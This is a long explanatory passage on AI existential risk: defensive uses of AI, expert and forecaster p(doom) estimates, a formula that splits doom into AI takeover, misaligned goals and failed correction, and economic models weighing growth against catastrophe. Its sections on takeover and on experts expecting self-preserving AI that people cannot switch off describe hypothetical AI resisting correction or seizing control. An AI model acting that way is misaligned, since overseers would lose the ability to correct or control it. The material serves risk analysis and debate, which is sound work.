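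Defenders have a better chance with software, because they can easily copy a repair to every computer. They can also search a program for flaws before releasing it, when attackers don't yet have access. In a 2025 contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43 of them. In the longer run, AI could help programmers prove mathematically that a critical program has no flaws of a certain kind.

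But a repair protects only the computers that receive it. Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours rather than days, and to disconnect old systems that they cannot repair or monitor. He admits that this advice is not new, which suggests that many organisations have not followed it. A hospital may depend on equipment that the manufacturer no longer updates, and replacing it could take years. If downloadable models are four to six months behind the best ones, defenders have about that long to use a new ability before everyone else can. A hospital that needs a year to replace its equipment would then be exposed for at least six months.

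Treaties raise a different problem, because both sides have to trust the evidence. AI could examine satellite images for missile sites or analyse earthquake records for signs of a nuclear test, allowing inspectors to check far more places than they could without it. But the country under inspection may suspect the software of spying, and the other country may suspect it of hiding violations. The 2015 contest that Assadi describes, in which harmless-looking code faked the results of a disarmament inspection, shows that both suspicions are reasonable. Countries would probably need to build such systems together and test them before relying on them in a crisis.

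The more people who are able to attack, the better defences have to be. In the earlier example, if ten million people had the means to cause mass destruction, about ten of them would try. Defences that stopped each attempt 99% of the time would still leave about a 10% chance that at least one succeeded. To reduce that chance to 1%, they would have to stop 99.9% of attempts. Limiting how many people had the means would achieve the same reduction with weaker defences. If only a million people had them, about one would try, and stopping 99% of attempts would be enough.

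Defences are most likely to arrive before attacks when defenders get the best models first, can put the results to use quickly, and have someone with a reason to pay for the work. Large software companies often meet all these conditions. Pandemic defence meets them less well, because a factory kept idle for an outbreak earns nothing until one happens. Nielsen argues more generally that companies will pay for safety that makes their products easier to sell, but that nobody profits directly from preventing a disaster that would have affected everyone. Governments would have to pay for much of the remaining protection, and start before an attack showed them what was missing.

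## How large do experts and forecasters think the risk is?

Estimates of the danger from AI differ by a factor of thousands. People in the field call such an estimate a p(doom), short for "probability of doom". *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects estimates from different people, including one below 0.01% from the computer scientist Yann LeCun and one above 95% from Yudkowsky. But the people giving these numbers are often answering different questions. Doom can mean that everyone dies, that people permanently lose control, or just that a very large disaster happens, and only some questions set a deadline.

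### Ord's figures and the surveys of AI researchers

The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known early estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at about one in ten. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) lists some of his other estimates, including one in 30 for an engineered pandemic and one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. Ord warned that any of these could easily be three times too high or too low. Later writers, including Growiec and Prettner, often repeat his one in six as the chance of extinction, although it covers every kind of existential catastrophe.

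The largest surveys cover researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Respondents in an early round gave a 5% chance that the effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). The median was 5% again in 2022. Extinction was only an example in that question, so respondents could have had a milder outcome in mind.

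*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2023 survey included a more precise question about the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version added a limit of 100 years. A third covered only catastrophes that happen because people cannot control advanced AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisers gave each person one version at random, and that the median answer to each version was 5% or 10%. The version about losing control had the highest median, which is odd because it covers only some of the catastrophes in the general version.

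The next round took place in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the general question had doubled, from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. A small shift in opinion was enough to double the median, because people tend to answer in round numbers and the median can jump from 5% to 10% once just over half of them answer at least 10%. In 2023 that share was between 41% and 51%, depending on the version, and in the new round it was 51% across all three versions.

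The median also doesn't show how widely the answers vary. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

Only about 10% of the people invited replied, and Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The results can depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the audience of an event at Harvard was asked a nearly identical question before the event began, the median answer was between 40% and 60%.

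### Superforecasters and specialists

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists spent the summer and autumn of 2022 making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The corresponding figures were 20% and 9% for a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

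The two groups differed more over AI. Specialists in AI put the chance that it would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The specialists' knowledge of the subject may explain part of the gap, but so may the way they were selected. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement.

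*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. For severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, the two groups gave 40% and 30%. Many of the sceptics evidently thought that AI could go very badly, but not this century. But the second question also described a broader outcome, so the longer horizon may not account for all of the change.

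People without training in probability are even more sensitive to how a question is asked. Members of the public gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction risk under one phrasing and 1 in 15 million under another.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The organisers of the tournament now run a standing panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. It includes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. In May and June 2026 they forecast the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. They did so for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the medians.

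| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These estimates include catastrophes far short of extinction, since one that just met the threshold would leave about seven billion people alive. Other studies use "catastrophe" for much smaller disasters. One study, summarised in the EA Forum post *New paper: Prioritizing Risks from AI*, set the threshold at a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The 272 experts in that study gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing such an event within five years.

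By October 2025, about 1,800 forecasters on the website Metaculus had answered *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), and their combined forecast was 1%. Another question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024), had 76 forecasters and a combined forecast of 2%. It is hard to reconcile this higher forecast with the first, because a fall to a few thousand people would usually mean extinction and AI is only one possible cause. The forecast for a third question, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), was also 2%. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI that matches people across most mental work. In March 2026, Growiec and Prettner found a higher Metaculus figure, a mean of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100. AI accounted for about three percentage points of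 that.

Some people who build AI give much higher estimates for shorter periods. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade.

| Outcome | Who answered | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | Tournament specialists, 2022 | 2100 | 3% |
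| AI causes extinction | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | Metaculus forecasters, 2025 | 2100 | 2% |
| AI causes extinction | Hubinger, 2026 | About 2036 | Over 10% |
| AI causes extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | AI researchers, 2023 | None | 5% |
| AI causes extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | AI researchers, December 2024 | None | 10% |
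| AI causes an existential catastrophe | Ord, 2020 | About 2120 | 10% |

The surveys of AI researchers combine extinction with disempowerment, so they don't show how much of the 10% is the risk of extinction. A respondent who thought disempowerment likely and extinction almost impossible could give the same answer as one who expected machines to kill everyone.

### Growiec and Prettner's formula

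A single number also says nothing about how the catastrophe would happen. The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner divide it into four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier events have happened:

- p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives within some chosen period. This is AI that does every economically valuable task better than people.
- p₂ is the chance that this AI then takes over the most important decisions, with people unable to interfere. People might hand these decisions over willingly.
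- p₃ is the chance that the AI's goals are misaligned when it takes over.
- p₄ is the chance that an AI whose goals were good at first cannot correct them when circumstances change or a flaw appears. An AI that can correct its goals is "corrigible".

Doom, which here means extinction or permanent disempowerment, can happen in two ways. Either the AI is misaligned from the start, or it starts out aligned but later goes wrong and cannot be corrected. Adding the two gives

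p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Someone with no idea about any of the four might set them all to 0.5.

| Path | Probability | With every value at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI does not arrive | 1 − p₁ | 50% |
| It arrives but does not take over | p₁(1 − p₂) | 25% |
| It takes over, with good goals that it can correct | p₁p₂(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄) | 6.25% |
| It takes over with bad goals | p₁p₂p₃ | 12.5% |
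| It takes over with good goals, which later fail | p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄ | 6.25% |

The last two rows add up to 18.75%. If engineers could guarantee good goals at the start (p₃ = 0), the total would fall only to 12.5%, because more systems would start out aligned and could then go wrong later. Carlsmith's calculation does not include this second path.

Growiec and Prettner also show how the formula could reproduce the estimates of well-known people such as LeCun, Yudkowsky and the heads of AI companies. They chose the component values themselves as illustrations, and they warn readers not to attribute them to the people named. Many combinations of values would give about the same total. For example, the result is about 20% if transformative AI is certain to arrive (p₁ = 1), p₂ and p₃ are both 0.3 and p₄ is 0.5, and it is almost the same if every value is 0.5. But with the first set of values people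 have a 70% chance of keeping control of the AI, while with the second there is an even chance that transformative AI never arrives.

Evidence about p₁ is easier to find than evidence about the rest. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI by 2050, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Raising p₁ to 0.9 and leaving the others at 0.5 would bring the total to 34%. But estimates of p₁ also depend on how the question is worded. In the December 2024 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but that every occupation would be automated only by 2098. In 2023, the corresponding dates were 2047 and 2116. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an essay on the EA Forum, takes such gaps as a sign that the respondents were not thinking carefully.

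Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that the formula excludes accidents and deliberate misuse, so it would not count an engineered pandemic that a cult started with an AI's help. It also treats a takeover by a well-meaning AI as a good outcome, although people would have permanently lost control. If every irreversible takeover counts as disempowerment, the probability of disempowerment is instead p₁p₂, which is 25% when both are 0.5.

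### Why experts disagree

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two clusters of beliefs. Experts in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others exaggerate the danger. Those in the other cluster see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. When asked whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, safety researchers averaged 1.3 on a five-point scale and academics averaged 2.9.

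Many of the experts did not know the arguments. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the term. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always switch an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

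The evidence that ignorance is the main cause of disagreement is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so differences in familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. People who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject. If ignorance were the main cause, reading an argument should change minds. Field tested this by giving participants one of four short texts. Their opinions hardly changed, whether they read Stuart Russell on alignment or a news article that never mentioned extinction. But a short text may not be enough to change anyone's view of what AI is, and the sample included only about ten safety researchers.

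About 42% of the experts agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, but 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Progress since then has made the distance of AGI a much weaker reason for low risk estimates, but it is still unclear whether AGI systems will be tools or agents.

### How much trust do such numbers deserve?

A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain can check whether it rained on about a tenth of those days, but nobody can check extinction forecasts this way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom), so each estimate depends on personal judgement about events that have never happened. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, therefore objects that a figure such as Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. According to International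 Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called the same figure "not an unreasonable estimate" but added "Nobody knows how to estimate it". A number is still clearer than a phrase like "a real possibility", which could mean 0.1% to one person and 30% to another.

Waiting will not quickly show which forecasts are right. Suppose someone considers two forecasts equally credible, one giving a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and the other practically none. If humanity survives the decade, the first forecast's credibility should drop only from 50% to 47%, because it also gave a 90% chance of survival.

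Forecasting contests have a further problem, because only survivors can collect the winnings. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of extinction is q and reports r. A common scoring rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, so the expected score is

(1 − q) ln(1 − r) + q ln r.

This is highest when r equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. But if humanity dies out, nobody is left to care about the second term. The first term alone is highest when r is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a half-joking comment on Metaculus that recommends this strategy, and suggests that some forecasters take it seriously. Figures from Metaculus may therefore be too low. Surveys avoid this bias, but their respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly.

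Researchers can check whether the forecasters with the best short-term records are more or less worried about long-term risk. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, but that superforecasters did worse on AI. For instance, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across all participants, however, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk, so the results do not show which group to believe about extinction.

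Forecasters have mostly continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In the December 2024 survey that produced the 10% risk estimate, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. However, most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far.

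This record is a good reason to expect powerful AI sooner than these groups did, and so a higher p₁ for any given deadline. It is much weaker evidence about p₂, p₃ and p₄, because someone can misjudge how soon machines will prove theorems and still be right about whether people can control them. Likewise, the company leaders predicted progress better, but their estimates of doom, which Growiec and Prettner put at about 10–25%, could still be wrong.

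The panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress show how large the correction could be. A person who accepts the median figures for 2100 (2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid), ignores any scenario in between, and gives rapid progress a 25% chance would put the overall risk of an AI catastrophe at 4%. If recent events raised that chance to 75%, the estimate would double to 8%. It could not exceed 10% unless the person also came to see rapid progress as more dangerous, so faster progress alone could not raise a sceptic's estimate to Yudkowsky's level.

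Low estimates can also mislead people about policy. A reader of Hanania's essay points out that some forecasters may give low numbers because they expect governments to prevent the disaster. Citing those numbers as a reason for governments to do nothing would be a mistake.

Smaller disasters may provide a test of these forecasts before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. Superforecasters evidently expect AI to do serious harm, and mainly doubt that the harm would be large enough to kill everyone.

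### AI's share of the total

Most of these forecasters consider AI the largest source of extinction risk. Ord's figures can be compared with the tournament medians, although his are for existential catastrophe and the medians are for extinction.

| Cause | Ord, within a century | Specialists, by 2100 | Superforecasters, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered disease | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
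| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| All causes | 17% | 6% | 1% |

The risk of extinction from natural causes is small by comparison. Based on the fossil record of *Homo sapiens*, it is at most about 0.1% a century, and based on the record of the whole genus, at most about 0.01%. Even the superforecasters' estimate of the risk from AI is above both limits.

AI's share is smaller for disasters that leave most people alive. Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, about twice their figure for AI. Metaculus forecasters attribute about 60% of the risk of extinction or near-extinction to AI, but they give a 27% chance that a global catastrophe, if one happens, will be due to an AI failure. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that AI's share is larger for extinction because AI could hunt down survivors.

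On the 2026 panel, the median expert attributed about 30% of catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is slow, and 67% if it is rapid. With rapid progress, the median forecasts were 10% for an AI catastrophe and 15% for one from any cause, which leaves about 5% for other causes. With slow progress, an AI risk of 2% and a share of 30% imply a total of nearly 7%, which also leaves about 5%. Medians do not combine exactly, but these suggest that the experts expect rapid progress to increase the risk from AI without much reducing the risk from other causes.

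The share of the total risk assigned to each cause depends partly on how forecasters classify deaths. If someone uses AI to design a virus, the deaths could count under AI, engineered disease, or both. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some experts gave AI a large share because they could hardly imagine a future catastrophe in which it played no part, while others treated war and disease as substantial separate dangers.

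## Does faster technological progress raise or lower the total risk?

Slowing technological progress can delay new dangers, but it can also prolong existing ones. The world already has nuclear weapons and the means to engineer diseases, and every year it stays in that condition adds to the cumulative risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner built an economic model of this trade-off and concluded that faster progress usually improves the odds of long-term survival. Their argument is strong for state risks, such as the risk from nuclear arsenals, but weaker for a step risk such as the introduction of machine intelligence.

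### Moving faster through dangerous levels

Suppose the hazard depends only on A, the level of technology, and that A keeps rising without limit. Some levels are more dangerous than others. For example, a world that can engineer a virus is safer once it can also detect and treat new diseases quickly. We can add up the cumulative risk X year by year or, since technology passes through each level once, level by level:

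X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA.

Here Ȧ is the speed of progress, so 1/Ȧ is the time the world spends at each level. Doubling the speed halves that time, and therefore the risk from that level.

A hypothetical civilisation must spend 50 years at a hazard of 0.1% a year and then 50 years at 0.3%, after which it is safe. Its cumulative risk is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20, and its chance of survival is 82%. If it gets through the first stage in 25 years instead, the cumulative risk falls to 0.175 and the chance of survival rises to 84%. People alive at the time might well still blame the speed-up, because they would see the hazard triple 25 years early.

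Stopping is the worst choice in this example. A civilisation that stayed in the first stage for ever would face a 0.1% hazard every year, so a catastrophe would eventually be certain, after 1,000 years on average. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard might fall at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the 20th century again.

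This argument assumes that the world is on course to become safe. If it is not, a catastrophe is certain at any ordinary speed of progress, and a temporary acceleration makes no difference. Technology seems to have made the world more dangerous so far, so we need a reason to expect the trend to reverse. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to reverse because richer people will pay more for safety.

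### Why richer societies might buy more safety

In the version of the model with policy, the hazard is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| A | Technology, measured by the most that people could consume | Grows by 2% a year |
| x | The fraction of that maximum they actually consume | Chosen by policy |
| δ̄ | The overall scale of the danger | 0.00012 |
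| α | How strongly technology raises the hazard | 1 |
| β | How strongly giving up consumption lowers it | 2 |

People who set x below 1 give up some consumption for safety, for example by paying for laboratories that watch for new diseases or by banning a profitable but dangerous process. With the values in the table, doubling A doubles the hazard, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology and spent the whole gain on safety would therefore keep its old standard of living and halve the hazard. This is possible only because β is greater than α; otherwise, people could stay safe only by becoming steadily poorer.

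Trammell and Aschenbrenner then consider a planner who weighs consumption today against the value of the future, and who cares less about later years. In a poor society, extra consumption is worth a great deal, so the planner leaves x at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and their lives are worth more. Eventually the planner starts to sacrifice consumption for safety, and the hazard begins to fall. Economists call a similar pattern in models of pollution a Kuznets curve, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner call theirs an "existential risk Kuznets curve".

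Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on a further number, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The value of consuming an amount C is

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ),

where C = 1 is a life no better than death. With γ = 1.5, consuming 4 units is worth 1, consuming 16 is worth 1.5, and consuming 100 is worth 1.8. No amount of consumption is worth more than 2. If γ is 1 or less, there is no such ceiling.

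Once sacrifices have begun, the planner balances the value of consuming slightly more against the extra danger to the future, whose value is v. This gives

δ = C^(1−γ)/(βv).

If γ is above 1, v approaches a ceiling while the numerator keeps shrinking. With γ = 1.5, the hazard eventually halves each time consumption quadruples, and the cumulative risk is finite. If γ equals 1, the hazard falls only as 1/t, which is too slow for indefinite survival. If γ is below 1, people always have so much to gain from consuming more that the hazard levels off above zero. Indefinite survival is therefore possible only if γ is above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic evidence that it is.

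In the long run, people in this model spend almost everything they could consume on safety. With the values above, x eventually falls by 1.2% a year, so the share of potential consumption that people keep halves about every 58 years. They still get richer, because technology grows faster than x falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore warn that their paper is not an argument against strict regulation. Growth lowers the risk in their model largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

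### What a ten-year leap is worth

Their worked case starts in 1949, when two superpowers could first fight a nuclear war, and the present is year 75. The hazard is now 0.1% a year, rises to about 0.18% by around 2049, and then declines. The chance of surviving indefinitely from now on is about 65%.

Suppose technology suddenly jumps ten years ahead. The world skips the risk it would have faced in those years, which is

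0.001 × ∫₀¹⁰ e^(0.02t) dt ≈ 0.011.

The chance of survival then rises by a factor of e^0.011, or about 1.011, from 65% to about 65.7%.

The gain is small partly because more than 90% of the cumulative risk comes after the peak. In the long run the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve, and a "time of perils" like this one would last for centuries.

The whole benefit would also disappear if the leap itself added a one-off 1.1% chance of catastrophe. Ord estimates the risk from AI at about nine times that, so even a modest increase in AI risk could outweigh ten years of progress on everything else.

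Very slow growth could still be disastrous in this model. If technology grew in proportion to a fixed power of time instead of by 2% a year, that power would have to be greater than five for people to have any chance of surviving indefinitely. Technology that improved by the same amount each year would make people richer forever, but too slowly for their spending on safety to prevent an eventual catastrophe.

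### When the danger lies in the step

For step risks, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard depend on the speed of progress as well:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · Ȧ^ζ · x^β.

The new exponent, ζ, determines how much more dangerous each year becomes when technology advances faster. If progress doubles in speed, the yearly hazard is 2^ζ times as high, but the same advances take half as long. Without any change in policy, the risk from those advances is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1).

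Policy can change the result, because the planner responds to the greater danger by sacrificing more consumption. The table shows the effect of briefly doubling the speed of technological progress, using β = 2 and γ = 1.5 and assuming the planner has already begun to sacrifice consumption.

| ζ | Risk without a policy response | Risk with the best policy response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | Halves | Halves |
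| 1 | Stays the same | Falls by 43% |
| 2 | Doubles | Falls by 34% |

With the best policy, faster progress would increase the risk only if ζ were above 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 here. But this result assumes that one safety measure can protect against any number of experiments at once, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner question. The assumption is reasonable for testing sewage for new viruses, since one programme can detect a leak from any laboratory, but wrong for protective equipment, which every laboratory has to buy for itself. They stress that the formula is not a thorough study of step risk.

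The December 2025 version of their paper puts more weight on combining the two kinds of risk. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the safest rate of growth may be finite, but is always above zero if there is any state risk. An example shows why. Suppose that reaching safety takes 100 years of progress at today's speed. State risk is 0.1% a year, and step risk is 0.025% a year today and rises with the square of the speed.

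| Speed | Years to safety | Total state risk | Total step risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 200 | 0.200 | 0.0125 | 81% |
| Today's | 100 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 88% |
| Twice today's | 50 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 90% |
| Four times today's | 25 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 88% |
| Ten times today's | 10 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 77% |

Here the safest speed is twice the current speed. Moving at ten times the current speed, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade, is more dangerous than moving at half the current speed. If today's step risk were four times as high, the current speed would be the safest.

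Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that the safest speed of technological progress is typically positive and may easily be high, and that growth and safety do not conflict below that speed. This does not establish that the world is currently moving more slowly than it should. 2PM, a business publication, took their paper to show something broader, that slowing down usually makes catastrophe more likely.

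For machine intelligence, ζ is probably above 1 at present. People learn from each system how to handle the next, and the investigation of Mythos 5 showed that this can take months. The faster companies develop new systems, the more of them they will build before they have learned from the earlier ones. If the danger depended only on how many systems people built, speed would make no difference, because they would eventually build the same ones anyway.

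AI could reduce this problem by doing safety research, which would then speed up along with everything else. Going slowly is also risky, because it would give more companies and governments time to catch up with the leader, and some of them might be careless. These points make ζ uncertain, but they do not justify treating AI as a pure state risk that people can escape by hurrying.

### How much risk is growth worth?

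Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask which speed of technological progress is safest, while the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept in return for greater wealth.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe his 2016 "Russian roulette" model as a case in which ζ equals 1. Equal proportional improvements in technology carry the same chance of catastrophe, however quickly they come. If each doubling carries a 1% chance, ten doublings leave about a 90% chance of survival, whether they take a century or a decade. Only stopping reduces the risk, and when γ is above 1, the planner eventually stops because people are so rich that a further improvement is not worth the danger.

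In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones applies similar reasoning to AI. In his simplest example, AI increases consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. People can turn it off at any time, ending the risk and keeping the wealth they have gained. At the start, a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in a year. It is worth continuing to run AI until that ratio reaches ten, when a 10% gain in consumption exactly offsets a 1% risk of extinction.

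| γ | Best time to run AI | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times as high | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times as high | 2.4% |

The results differ so much because, when γ is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the one before. Houlden (2024) explains in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* that if the value of consumption has no limit, a guarantee of infinite growth could justify any risk short of certain extinction. When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would make a year of life in Jones's example only a sixth more valuable, so people whose consumption would otherwise stay the same should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction to get it.

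Longer lives could matter more than greater wealth. According to SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, Jones found that if AI also halved mortality, the risk that cautious people should accept would rise from 4% to 25% or more. This is because each extra year of life is valuable in itself, whereas extra consumption in the same year adds less and less value.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that many models of this kind treat stagnation as perfectly safe. Jones's planner can eliminate the risk of extinction by turning AI off, but real people would still face the risks of nuclear war and engineered diseases. If AI could reduce those dangers, people would have a reason to build it even if they had no interest in becoming richer. The strength of that reason depends on which dangers arrive first.

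### The order of inventions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom made a case for developing superintelligence before other dangerous technologies, such as advanced nanotechnology. A well-aligned superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would do little to reduce the danger from superintelligence. If superintelligence came first, people might have to survive only the risks from superintelligence, rather than the risks from both.

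Suppose introducing superintelligence carries a 10% risk and some new biological technology carries a 3% risk. If superintelligence comes first and removes the biological danger, the total risk is 10%. If the biological technology comes first, people have to survive both, and the total risk is 1 − 0.97 × 0.90, or 12.7%.

Bostrom also saw an advantage in superintelligence arriving later, because people would have more time to learn how to control it and civilisation might become wiser. In the example, facing the biological risk first is safer if the extra time reduces the risk from superintelligence from 10% to less than 7.2%. Surviving a disaster might also teach governments to cooperate, although it could just as easily leave them poorer and more suspicious of one another.

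McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce the total risk if AI accounts for a large share of it, and to increase the total if most of the danger comes from other technologies. McAleese adds that a war could make AI more dangerous, and so could a stockpile of computers that lets developers advance suddenly after a delay.

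Estimates of AI's share of the total risk have risen a great deal. At a 2008 conference in Oxford, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed researchers on global catastrophic risks. The median estimates were 19% for human extinction by 2100 and 5% for extinction caused by superintelligent AI. AI therefore made up about a quarter of the total, but by 2020 it made up more than half of Ord's 17%, which weakened the case for hurrying to build it.

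### How long should people wait?

We can work out the best delay in a simple case. Let λ be the yearly state risk that AI would remove, and p(t) the step risk of introducing AI after t years. The chance of surviving both is

W(t) = e^(−λt) × (1 − p(t)).

Suppose the state risk is 0.1% a year. The step risk starts at 10%, and each year of preparation removes a tenth of whatever is left.

| Delay | Chance of a catastrophe while waiting | Step risk of introducing AI | Chance of surviving both |
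|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10% | 90.0% |
| 10 years | 1.0% | 3.5% | 95.6% |
| 22 years | 2.2% | 1.0% | 96.9% |
| 50 years | 4.9% | 0.05% | 95.1% |
| 100 years | 9.5% | Practically 0 | 90.5% |

Waiting lowers the total risk as long as another year of preparation reduces the step risk by more than the year itself adds. If preparation reduces the step risk p at a continuous rate r, and waiting adds risk at a rate λ, the two balance when p = λ/(λ + r). If the step risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105, and the best time to go ahead is after about 22 years, when the step risk has dropped to 0.94%. Waiting a century would leave the total risk only slightly lower than going ahead immediately.

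The answer changes with the assumptions.

| Yearly fall in the step risk | State risk of 0.1% a year | State risk of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Wait 22 years | Wait 1.4 years |
| 2% | Wait 37 years | Do not wait |

Slow preparation can favour either a longer delay or none at all, depending on how dangerous it is to wait. A longer delay makes sense if waiting is fairly safe, because it gives the work more time. If waiting is dangerous, the slow progress made during a delay does not outweigh the risk of waiting.

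By the same rule, another year of delay is worthwhile only if preparation during that year lowers AI's step risk enough to offset that year's other risks. On the figures from the 2008 survey, the risk from everything except AI is about 0.17% a year, so preparation would have to reduce AI's step risk by at least 3.3%, for example from 5% to 4.83%. On Ord's figures, the other risks come to about 0.08% a year, so a reduction of 0.7% would be enough. This assumes that successful AI would remove every other risk. If it removed only half of them, even less preparation would justify waiting.

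New biological technologies could also raise the state risk during the delay. Powerful AI that falls short of machine intelligence could too, by helping people make weapons. If a pause stopped work on the most advanced systems but let existing ones spread, λ might rise towards the 1% in the right-hand column, which would make the best delay much shorter.

### The interests of people alive today

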